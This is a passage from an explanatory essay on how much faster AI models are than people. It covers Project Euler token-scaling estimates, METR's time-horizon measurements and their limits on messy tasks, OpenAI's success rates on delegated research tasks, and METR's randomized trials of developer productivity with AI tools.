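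A more serious limitation is that token counts leave out the time an AI's programs take to run, while people's recorded times include waiting for their programs. The AI could run code up to 200 times per attempt. By tokens alone, GPT-5.4's speed-up rises from 4.4x on the 24-minute problem to 10x on the four-hour problem. Suppose its programs ran for one minute on the shorter problem and an hour on the longer one. Its speed-up would then fall from 3.8x to 2.9x. The study has no data on how long the AI's programs ran, so we don't know whether $b$ would stay below 1 if we measured in minutes instead of tokens.

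Some of the fastest solvers may have used AI themselves, especially on the most recent problems. The measurements would then understate the speed-up over unaided people. This could also lower $b$, if AI shortened people's times most on the easy problems.

A person on Project Euler can also submit repeated guesses and learn each time whether the guess was right, while most of the plain models had to give a single final answer. People were racing to be first, but the models weren't rewarded for finishing quickly. These conditions give a model good reason to check its answer several times, which uses more tokens even when it solved the problem at once.

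### Why might harder problems favor the AI?

Holmes and Schmitt offer five explanations, which they call speculative, for why models that compare so well with strong solvers on most of these puzzles still failed on the hardest, and why AI hadn't visibly accelerated research mathematics. They wrote in June 2026, and the second point quickly became dated. By August, Gowers was discussing what The Next Web calls genuine successes, although he thought that experts often found the AI's approach less novel on a closer look.

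One explanation is that the puzzles require both thinking and programming, and AI is much faster at programming. In the researchers' example, a person thinks for 30 minutes and programs for two hours, while an AI thinks for 45 minutes and programs for 15 minutes. The AI is 2.5x faster overall, although it is slower at thinking. An AI can also use its fast programming to avoid some thinking, by trying many strategies in code instead of working out which one is right.

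This explains a high speed-up better than a growing one. If programming took up 80% of a person's time on every problem, the speed-up would be 2.5x at every difficulty and $b$ would be 1. For $b$ to fall below 1, programming would have to take up a larger share of the time on harder problems. That may be true of Project Euler, but it seems less likely in pure mathematics, where the hard part is often finding the idea.

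Another possibility is that models waste effort on easy problems, which researchers call overthinking. Suppose an AI needs 1,000 tokens for every minute a person would need, so that its true $b$ is 1, but also uses 16,500 tokens on every problem to check its answer and try other methods. A 10-minute problem then takes 26,500 tokens and a 100-minute problem takes 116,500. That is 4.4 times as many, the same increase as for GPT-5.4, so a fixed overhead of this size could produce the entire effect.

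There is good evidence that reasoning models overthink, but less evidence that they do it this much. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 often used about 1,000 tokens, and sometimes about 3,000, on simple sentences. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* reports that the same model used far more tokens to square a number than to do an addition and then square the result. But these tasks are much easier than any Project Euler puzzle, and DeepSeek-R1 is an older model. A direct test would be to ask the models to answer as quickly as possible and repeat the fit, which Holmes and Schmitt suggest but didn't try.

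AI models may also be able to use more standard techniques than people can. Most Project Euler problems reduce to a known technique, so the AI only has to identify the right one, while a person who hasn't learned it has to improvise. This advantage would disappear in research that requires new definitions or theories.

The other two explanations are more about the failures than the exponent. Small errors may build up over a long chain of reasoning, especially once the model has written most of the text in its context. Current systems may also lack the memory and supporting software to keep returning to an unfinished argument over weeks or months, as researchers do.

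### Is human time a good measure of difficulty for AI?

The power law is useful only if problems that take people longer also take AI more work. The best-known evidence comes from Evelina Fedorenko's team at MIT. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, Andrea de Varda and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same seven types of problems, including arithmetic, intuitive reasoning and puzzles with colored grids. They timed people to the millisecond and counted the models' tokens. An early abstract, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, reported that human times and token counts matched for four types of reasoning.

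Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report an average correlation between human time and DeepSeek-R1's token counts of 0.57 among problems of the same type and 0.97 across types. Within a type, then, human time accounts for about a third of the variation in tokens. It is a very good guide to whether arithmetic takes the model more tokens than grid puzzles do, but a mediocre guide to which of two arithmetic problems will take more.

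Critics doubt that token counts measure effort. Hu and Wang describe an experiment by Vankov and colleagues in which a model wrote a long chain of reasoning for 2 + 2. In the same experiment, changing the model's effort setting hardly affected its accuracy on five of six tasks. Vankov and colleagues concluded that models may have learned how much to write instead of adjusting their effort to the problem.

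Hu and Wang ran two open models from OpenAI at low, medium and high effort, and the correlation with human time stayed almost the same. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the effort setting barely changed how much the models wrote. It is more convincing that the models used more tokens on the harder version of an arithmetic problem, such as a sum with carrying rather than one without, in 47 of 48 comparisons. Whether a model has learned to write more on hard problems or adjusts its output each time doesn't matter for the speed-up, since the tokens take just as long to generate.

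Longer questions take more time to read, which could make human time correlate with the number of tokens a model uses even if the questions were equally difficult. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) corrected for this. In the experiment, 120 people read short stories, 160 in total, and chose the better of two explanations for each. After the correction, the correlations between human time and tokens ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 for seven reasoning models. People and models also found the same stories difficult. People chose correctly 83% of the time on stories that DeepSeek-R1 got right and 48% of the time on those it got wrong.

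Some of the correlations are weak because single answers vary by chance. When Arthur averaged many runs of one model at a more random setting, its correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. Averaging had a much larger effect in Davidson (2026), *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, in which 1,854 people and six models decided which of two social media posts was more likely to break a rule against hate speech. The correlation between human time and tokens was 0.15 to 0.19 for single decisions, but it rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson grouped the decisions by the kinds of offensive language in the posts.

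None of these correlations shows whether the speed-up grows or shrinks. The correlation between the logarithms is perfect if tokens double every time the human time doubles, and also if they quadruple. But $b$ is 1 in the first case, so the speed-up stays constant, and 2 in the second, so the speed-up halves with each doubling of the human time.

Davidson does report enough to estimate the exponent for one change in difficulty. When both posts contained the same slur, people took 31% longer to decide than on other pairs, while the models used 51% to 306% more tokens, depending on the model. This gives a $b$ between 1.5 and 5.1, so the models' advantage shrank on the harder decisions, as Gowers would predict. But the human times include reading the posts and clicking, which take about as long for an easy decision as for a hard one. Suppose an easy decision takes 10 seconds, of which 7 go to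 reading and clicking. A 31% increase would then raise thinking time from 3 seconds to 6.1, and $b$ for thinking time alone would be between 0.6 and 2.0.

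## What happens when the problem is not well defined?

Nearly all the speed-ups so far come from *well-defined tasks*, which are self-contained and have a clear goal and a success test that a program can apply. A lot of paid work isn't like that. A manager might tell the expert in the running example that last month's sales figures look wrong. The expert would then have to ask colleagues what the figures should look like, find out whether the data or the software is at fault, and decide when the explanation is good enough. No program could check the answer. METR's researchers call such features *messiness*. Messiness can shrink a speed-up by making the AI fail more often, making its answers harder to check, or adding time that the AI can't shorten, such as the wait for a colleague's reply.

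### How test tasks differ from ordinary work

Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people. Sometimes nobody is sure what needs doing, the goal may change along the way, and people can disagree afterwards about whether the job went well.

Kwa and colleagues list several such differences between their own tasks and real ones, and Witkin quotes the list to argue that METR's tasks are too contrived to reveal much about real work. A program scores every task, so the answer has to fit a fixed format, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgments. None of the tasks involves working with or against others, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. The tasks also have little hidden context, because Kwa and colleagues base their human times on people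 who know the field but have no special knowledge of the task, so the instructions have to supply most of what a solver needs.

Trying things quickly, as the agents did on RE-Bench, works well when a bad attempt does little harm. On a company's live customer database, the damage from one bad attempt could take more time to repair than the task was worth. Someone would probably insist on approving each step, and the agent could then work no faster than that person could approve its steps.

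### Why training favors problems that a program can check

Test tasks also resemble the tasks companies train their models on. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. If the problem has a numerical answer or a set of software tests, a program can score a huge number of attempts with little effort. Scoring is much harder when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, gives the example of choosing a new research direction.

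Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that by October 2025, developers were training all major general-purpose models this way, with striking results in fields where answers are easy to verify. Since the start of that year, the best score had risen from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, and from about 10% to 25% on FrontierMath. They also warn that developers sometimes tune models to benchmarks in ways that don't carry over smoothly to real applications.

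In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. METR therefore expects every benchmark to be easier for AI than real work in the same field, even if no model has seen the questions before.

A forum post, *How to game the METR plot*, similarly objects that METR measures models on tasks their developers are actively trying to improve on. It also claims that the exponential trend follows almost automatically from the curve METR fits, which seems too strong. The curve does turn equal gains in the log-odds of success into equal multiples of the time horizon, so steady gains will look exponential. But it doesn't guarantee that gains will be steady or determine the doubling time. The first objection is harder to dismiss, because a developer that trained heavily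 on tasks like METR's could raise its model's horizon without making it much better at other work.

### Do AIs do worse on messier tasks?

Kwa and colleagues tested whether messiness affects performance by rating the longer tasks in their collection on 16 factors, such as whether resources are limited, the situation is novel or the environment changes while the agent is working. They report that, among tasks that take people equally long, the models did much worse on the messier ones.

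However, success on the messier tasks rose at about the same rate as on the cleaner ones, with no sign of a plateau. If messiness shortens every model's horizon by the same factor, progress on messier tasks is just as fast but runs a fixed time behind. With a doubling time of seven months, a horizon half as long puts the messier tasks seven months behind, and one an eighth as long puts them 21 months behind.

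The comparison covers a narrow range, because even the messiest of these tasks is scored automatically and involves no other people. Witkin's objection therefore still applies to work much messier than anything in the collection. Kwa and colleagues accept that progress could be meaningfully slower on the full set of tasks needed to automate a software engineer's job. Witkin goes further and says that we can learn almost nothing about such questions from the benchmark. That claim is hard to reconcile with the result on messier tasks, where progress could have plateaued but didn't.

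The researchers also read transcripts to see how agents fail. Agents seemed to struggle most when they got no clear feedback or had to find information themselves. Of 31 failed runs by GPT-4, 12 involved repeating an action that had already failed, and 8 involved giving up too early. For o1, a later model, only 2 of 32 failures came from repetition, but 16 came from giving up too early. The two sets of failures aren't quite comparable, since o1 failed on harder tasks. Still, an agent that can't tell whether it has finished will presumably do worse when there is no test to run.

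### Code that passes the tests

Even in programming, an automatic test covers only part of what people want. It can show that a function returns the right number, but usually not whether the code is readable, well documented or consistent with the rest of the project. Maintainers care about these qualities because they have to read and change the code later.

METR (2025) compared the two standards on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, all taken from its trial with experienced developers. It scored the agents' work both with the original developers' tests and by manual review. Fifteen of the issues came from a project with 8 million lines of code. METR chose only issues for which the original developer had written tests, so the sample still leans toward work that a program can check.

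The issues had taken the maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours (78 minutes). How much faster an AI is depends heavily on the standard its code has to meet. If an AI instantly produced code that passed every test, its speed-up by that standard would be infinite, but if a maintainer then needed 26 minutes to bring the code up to the project's standards, the speed-up for an average issue would be 3x.

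According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, AI agents at OpenAI often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

### Large differences between fields

Time horizons vary far more between fields than between the cleaner and messier software tasks. METR applied its method to nine existing benchmarks, using published scores and measured or estimated human times. For science questions, contest mathematics and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. For visual computer use, in which an agent operates websites or desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, so a model with a 100-minute horizon in mathematics would have a horizon of only one to two and a half minutes in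 computer use.

Computer use was improving about as fast as the other fields, and METR put it about two years behind them. This is consistent with a 50-fold gap, which is between five and six doublings, or just under two years at four months each. Self-driving improved more slowly. METR, using a different method, estimated that Tesla's system was doubling only about every 20 months.

These figures go up to early 2025 and are rough. For OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, METR estimated human times from the length of demonstrations and corrected them for how often people succeed. When only an overall score was available, METR also had to assume how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

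The gap isn't good evidence about poorly defined problems either. OSWorld's developers traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, and an agent can have this problem with its tools even when the goal is clear. The comparison does show that a horizon measured in one field can be wrong by a factor of 50 or more in another. METR says it doesn't know how large the gap is between benchmarks and real tasks, or whether that gap is a constant factor or a difference in the rate of progress.

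### METR's update of November 2026

In its February progress report, METR (2026) called its enlarged collection of tasks nearly saturated, meaning that the best models solved almost everything in it. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but Lee notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model failed so few tasks that METR had little evidence for an upper limit.

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update covering publicly available models and the abilities most relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

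In one of the judgment tasks, models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's researchers scored the designs and didn't consider any of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

A model can probably write an evaluation much faster than a researcher can. But if none of its designs is useful, its time per success is infinite, and the researchers who read them have lost time. (To compare the models with people, we would also need to know how often METR's staff find a colleague's design useful. It is presumably more than never, but it may be far from always.)

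The result on philosophical arguments could also matter for training. If models judge arguments as well as people do, they could provide the scores that reinforcement learning needs in fields without automatic tests. If they judge worse, training on their scores may reproduce their mistakes in other models.

Whether an AI seems to succeed at research can also depend on who scores the work. Suppose an agent runs every experiment a research question calls for, but the researchers who asked the question reject the agent's conclusion. A benchmark that only checked whether the experiments ran would count this as a success.

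People at OpenAI also say judgment is what AI does least well. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), some researchers there said agents still lack "research taste". Staff who worked on GPT-6 Astra's initial training credited people with all the central ideas they named, though models helped implement them. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

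### The tasks OpenAI's researchers delegate

Most of this evidence comes from tasks that someone chose for a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November, has data on tasks that the company's researchers gave to agents in the course of their work:

| Estimated human time | Estimated success in March | Estimated success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
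| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depends on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run a finished model (inference). *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives two more figures from OpenAI, 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested.

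Inference code is at the bottom of the list, even though it has to run and a program can test much of it, so the difference between clean and messy work doesn't fully explain the order. Inference code may be difficult for other reasons, such as the size of the existing system or the consequences of a mistake.

OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human times. Nobody timed a researcher doing the same tasks without AI. The estimates may be accurate on average, but they don't support precise claims about how long people would have taken.

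The mix of tasks can also change over time, and Infobae reports that OpenAI acknowledges this may explain part of the improvement. If half of the delegated tasks were monitoring and half were writing inference code, the average success rate would be 52%. If researchers learned to delegate three monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate would rise to about 66% without any improvement in the AI. But people also tend to try harder tasks as they come to trust a tool, which could make the figures understate how much the AI has improved.

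In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". The September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Human direction helps explain how the system can meet this definition with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks of that length over the previous six months. The system may still have saved time on those tasks, but they took up part of the researcher's day.

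### Do real tasks contradict the time horizon?

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data show AI is far less capable on real work than benchmarks suggest, and is improving more slowly. Naam calculates that the length of task AI completes 80% of the time is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which released a similar chart with its Gemini Argon model. The benchmark trend predicts about nine hours for OpenAI, which is 33 times as long, and about six hours for Google, which is 41 times as long.

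Those nine hours are a projection. Naam starts from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and uses the rule that five more points double the 80% horizon. The longest measured 80% horizon that Naam cites is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, and the projection adds another factor of about two. The projection may be right, because OpenAI's researchers were using newer models by October, but it is less certain than a measurement.

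The human times probably don't measure the same thing either. Naam acknowledges that METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer and that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, a tenfold difference would reduce the gap from 33x to 3.3x. In METR's repository, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, which would reduce the gap to between 1.8x and 6.6x. Those ratios came from jobs that took a maintainer 20 minutes or less, but the tasks at issue here are about that long.

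Success is also harder when the request itself may be faulty. Researchers sometimes ask for something ambiguous or impossible, and an agent's tools sometimes break. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for this and says the uncertainty doesn't change the overall conclusions much.

An 80% horizon is very sensitive to impossible requests, though. If 15% of requests are impossible, an AI has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With METR's average curve, an AI succeeds 94% of the time on tasks about 25 times shorter than its 50% horizon, and 80% of the time on tasks about five times shorter, so the impossible requests would make its 80% horizon about five times shorter. If more than 20% of requests are impossible, no AI can reach 80% at any task length.

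Whether to leave out unclear requests depends on what we want to know. Including them distorts a comparison with METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions. But real users write unclear requests and lose time when the AI misunderstands them.

AI still seems to have shorter time horizons on real research tasks than on METR's, perhaps by a factor of two to seven after allowing for which people the human times come from. If that factor stays constant, progress on real tasks is delayed but not slower. Even a 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. If horizons on real tasks are also growing more slowly, the gap will keep widening.

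Naam argues that it is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. We can make a rough check with OpenAI's published success rates. If we place the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints, and draw METR's type of curve through them, we get:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
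| October | 133 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Doubling time | 5 months | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew nearly as fast as it did on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon barely increased. By this calculation, agents got much better at long tasks but not much more reliable on short ones. We would expect this pattern if many failures on short tasks come from unclear requests and broken tools, which a better model can't always fix.

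But the figures in the 80% column are sensitive to small changes in the data, because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the two groups. If the March success rate on the longer tasks had been 15% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon in March would have been under 6 minutes, and it would have doubled every four and a half months. Naam had monthly data for more task lengths, so that estimate may be more reliable, though it still depends on which tasks the researchers delegated. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't be used to measure the rate of improvement. The evidence that AI is less capable on real tasks is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is improving more slowly on them.

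### What lower success does to the speed-up

Most of these studies measured only success rates and horizons, not speed. But we can use the earlier formula for delegating a task to see what OpenAI's success rates might mean for someone's time. The formula adds the time for the attempt, the time to check it and the expected time spent redoing failures.

Take the running example again, with a 10-minute attempt at a problem that takes an expert 120 minutes. The autonomous speed-up is 12x in every row of this table. An easy check takes 20 minutes, as before, and a hard one takes 60 minutes because the expert has to reconstruct what the AI did and decide whether it answers the right question:

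| Type of task | Success rate | Speed-up with an easy check | Speed-up with a hard check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 2.2x | 1.3x |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | 1.9x | 1.2x |
| All tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 46% | 1.3x | 0.89x |
| Launching training runs | 35% | 1.1x | 0.81x |
| Writing inference code | 25% | 1.0x | 0.75x |

With the harder check, delegating starts to save time at a success rate of 58% instead of 25%. The average success rate for two-to-four-hour tasks is 46%, so whether delegating such a task saves time depends on how hard the result is to check.

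These aren't estimates of how much time OpenAI's researchers save. The success rates for each type of task cover jobs of many lengths. Researchers can also avoid delegating jobs they expect to go badly, which would make the real speed-ups higher. But messy tasks take longer to explain, especially when the context isn't written down. If a researcher spends 15 minutes writing down what a colleague would already know, the best speed-up in the table falls from 2.2x to 1.7x.

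With the puzzling sales figures, the expert would also spend some of the 120 minutes waiting for other people. If colleagues need 40 minutes to answer a question before the work can start, the AI has to wait for them too. Even if it then finished instantly and nobody needed to check its answer, the speed-up would be 3x.

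## How much faster do people finish real work with AI?

Estimates of how much time people save by delegating messy work to AI depend on guesses about how long they spend explaining the task, waiting and checking the result. Researchers can replace these guesses by timing people who work with AI, but they also need to know how long the same work would have taken without it. Nobody can observe that directly, because a person who has solved a problem with AI can't then solve it for the first time without it.

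Researchers therefore need a comparison group, and the tasks people chose to do by hand aren't a fair one. Suppose a developer uses AI for small jobs, which take an hour with or without it, and does large jobs by hand in three hours. The AI seems to give a 3x speed-up although it has no effect. If a coin flip decides which jobs the developer does with AI, both groups get a similar mix of small and large jobs. Any difference in average time is then due to the AI or to chance.

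### Randomizing tasks, people or AI models

When researchers randomize tasks, each participant does some with AI and some without. The result shows how much faster AI makes those people at the kind of task they brought to the experiment. Differences in skill mostly cancel out because everyone works both ways, so a small number of participants can be enough. But they all have to agree to do part of their work without AI.

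When researchers randomize people, one group has AI for everything and the other has none. This design can also capture effects that build up over weeks, such as getting better at using the tool, but it needs many more participants because some people are much faster than others. Suppose 50 people do a task with AI and another 50 do it without, and their times vary as much as those of METR's contractors. Chance alone could then raise or lower the measured speed-up by a factor of 1.4, so a true speed-up of 1.25x could be measured as anything from 0.9x to 1.75x.

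Long experiments of this kind also tend to measure something other than speed. According to iProfesional's *Un experimento sin ChatGPT en el trabajo midió menos soledad*, researchers from Stanford, Oxford and Carnegie Mellon paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, one group for 14 days and a control group for one day. They detected no change in how long people worked each day. AI may still have been saving people time, since someone with an eight-hour job may work eight hours either way and get less done without AI. The groups may also have become less comparable, because 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey but only 74% of the control group did.

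The third option is to randomize which AI model people use. This measures how much faster people work with one model than with another. Because everyone has AI, nobody has to give up their tools, but the experiment can't measure how much time AI saves compared with working without it.

### METR's 2025 trial

In the best-known experiment with randomized tasks, METR found that experienced developers were slower with AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and offer changes to. The developers had worked on their project for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

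Each developer listed real jobs they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and split up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each job would take with and without AI before METR randomly assigned it to one of the two conditions. The 246 jobs took an average of two hours each.

When the list of tasks is fixed in advance, AI can't affect what counts as one task. Becker and colleagues cite field studies in which AI raised developers' output by 14% to 51%, measured by lines of code, saved changes or pull requests. A developer can raise these counts by writing longer code or splitting one change into several, without getting more done.

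When METR allowed AI, the developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own working time, including time spent on changes after another developer had reviewed the code. The times therefore cover meeting the project's standards as well as getting the code to run.

| | Change in time with AI | Speed-up | Time for a job that takes 2 hours without AI |
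|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% | 1.6x | 73 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% | 1.6x | 74 minutes |
| Developers' own forecast | −24% | 1.3x | 91 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25x | 96 minutes |
| METR's measurement | +19% | 0.84x | 143 minutes |

The confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown could be very small. The data are much harder to reconcile with the 20% time saving that the developers still believed in after finishing. Their mistake is understandable, since they did each job only once, either with AI or without it, and never saw how long it would have taken under the other condition.

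Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown, partly by labeling 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence that five contributed to it and evidence that six did not. For the other ten, the evidence was mixed, unclear or missing. They couldn't rule out that the experiment itself had distorted the result, but the slowdown persisted across many ways of analyzing the data.

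The developers' familiarity with the code is a likely cause. METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers showed that people can be many times faster in code they know. A developer who knows which line to change has little time to save and may need longer to explain the job to an AI than to do it. The projects were also hard for AI because they were very large and their reviewers expected more than working code, so a developer might spend a long time bringing an AI's draft up to standard.

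Overconfidence probably played a part as well. The developers were free to ignore the AI, so if they had used it only where it saved time, they wouldn't have been slower on average. They may have had other reasons to use it, though, such as making the work less tiring. Some were also new to the tool. Although 93% had used language models before, only 44% had used Cursor, and METR gave them just basic training.

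Earlier experiments found large speed-ups on simpler work. In one by Peng and colleagues, which Becker and colleagues describe, developers using AI wrote a very basic web server in 56% less time, a speed-up of 2.3x. That task needs no knowledge of an existing project, and the AI had probably seen many similar programs in training. The two results are compatible if AI saves a lot of time on small, self-contained programs and little on changes to a mature project.

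It's risky to generalize from 16 people in one unusual setting. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates what repeats of the trial might find if the effect of AI varied between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. Even without further progress in AI, the 95% range runs from 55% less time to 193% more (a speed-up of 2.2x to 0.34x). Most of that width comes from the assumed variation rather than METR's data, but the assumption seems reasonable for a tool whose usefulness depends so much on the job.

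The AI models in the trial are also from early 2025. METR puts the 50% time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about an hour, measured by how long tasks take contractors who don't know the code. Many of the developers' two-hour jobs would have taken such a contractor far longer, so the model could rarely have done a whole job by itself. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours.

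### The follow-up with newer tools

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, when developers were beginning to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In February, METR (2026) published the results, which cover 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and METR recruited the other 47 developers from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer.

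| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Follow-up, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Follow-up, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

METR reports a "speedup of -18%" for returning developers, meaning that their tasks took 18% less time with AI, not more. Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that other people have presented the figure as proof of an 18% productivity boost. Taking 18% less time would mean getting 22% more done per hour, though. The figure covers only the ten returning developers, and METR considers the data too unreliable to support a firm estimate for anyone.

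Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither group clearly got faster. The gain was smaller among new developers, but the two intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. The smaller gain is still a little surprising, because if large, mature projects were one reason for the first slowdown, AI should help more on small, new ones.

### Why METR doesn't trust the follow-up

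By late 2025, METR found it harder to recruit and keep developers for its study because more of them refused to do half of their work without AI, even for pay. Those who refused probably included many who gain the most from AI, so the measured speed-up is likely too low.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers METR surveyed also said they hadn't submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

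A single task like that can make a big difference. Suppose a developer has one, along with ten two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference. All the work takes 40 hours without AI and 22 hours with it, a speed-up of 1.8x. If the developer submits only the ten ordinary tasks, the experiment shows no speed-up at all. (METR's method works like a geometric mean, so it would have shown only 1.23x even with the long task included.)

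METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. It attributes most of the refusals to rising expectations of AI, but the pay and the tools changed together, so METR can't separate their effects with this data.

The tasks done with and without AI didn't stay comparable after METR assigned them. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers gave up mainly on the slow tasks, the average time without AI would be too short and the estimated speed-up too low. Others said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, so the times don't always measure equivalent work.

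Agents have made it harder to record how long a task takes. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes writing a request, works on something else for an hour while the agent runs, and then spends 10 minutes checking the result. The developer could report 20 minutes or 80. If the task takes two hours by hand, the speed-up is 6x in the first case and 1.5x in the second. The problem gets worse with several agents, because the developer keeps switching between tasks.

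METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound and that AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. But it considers the data only very weak evidence about how much more.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) tried to estimate how large the missing gains might be. Across all the published data, tasks took 6% less time with AI. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had expected to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. Developers therefore seem to have some idea of where AI will help, which makes it more plausible that they held back the tasks with the largest gains. For the developer who benefited most, the estimated saving was 25%.

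TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains in the data. This raises the overall saving to about 20%, a speed-up of 1.25x. TFD chose these assumptions to favor a high figure and doesn't present the result as a best guess. Still, the true speed-up could be higher, because the calculation can't account for gains much larger than any in the data, such as those on the participant's 20-hour tasks.

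Speed-ups could also look too large if dependence on AI has made people slower without it. *cyborg evals*, a LessWrong post, argues that engineers who depend on AI now work more slowly without it than engineers did before such tools existed. Its example is a task that took engineers 8 hours in 2024 and would take them 20 hours today without AI. If they can do it in 4 hours with AI, the speed-up is 5x compared with the same people working unaided now, but only 2x compared with people in 2024.

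The 5x figure is more useful to an engineer deciding whether to use AI this afternoon, since they can't go back to 2024. The 2x figure is a better estimate of how much faster software development has become.

### Comparing two AI models on one task

METR listed several ways to avoid these problems. It could run short, intensive experiments at higher pay, or give everyone the same task so that participants can't choose what to submit. It could also randomize developers instead of tasks, so that nobody could hold back the tasks most suited to AI. But METR expects that more of the keenest AI users would then refuse to take part, since they might have to work without AI for the whole experiment.

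In its November 2026 pilot, METR gave participants the same task and randomly assigned which AI model they used. The task was to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model (training it further for a particular purpose). METR found that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active human time to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, which is the 1.8x speedup mentioned earlier.

Everyone in the pilot had an AI, so it didn't measure the speed-up over working without one. Its results are consistent with people needing either 12 hours or 7.2 hours to reach the same result unaided. At 12 hours, the speed-up would be 1.5x with Opus 4.6 and 2.7x with Fable 5. At 7.2 hours, Fable 5 would still give a speed-up of 1.6x, but Opus 4.6 would slow people down to 0.9x their unaided speed.

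The 1.8x ratio could also change if the target were easier or harder than the one METR used, which was the result the Opus 4.6 group reached after eight hours. The ratio does change with the target when an AI works alone. Only active human time counts, so the participants with Fable 5 may not have finished in less calendar time.

A single task can't show how much better Fable 5 is at research in general. Making a script faster is a well-defined problem, and people and AI can measure their progress by running the code, so the newer model may have had a larger advantage here than it would have on messier work. The method looks promising, though, because nobody has to work without AI. METR could use a series of such experiments to track how much each generation of models adds, even after comparisons with unaided people become impractical.

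### A randomized trial in product design

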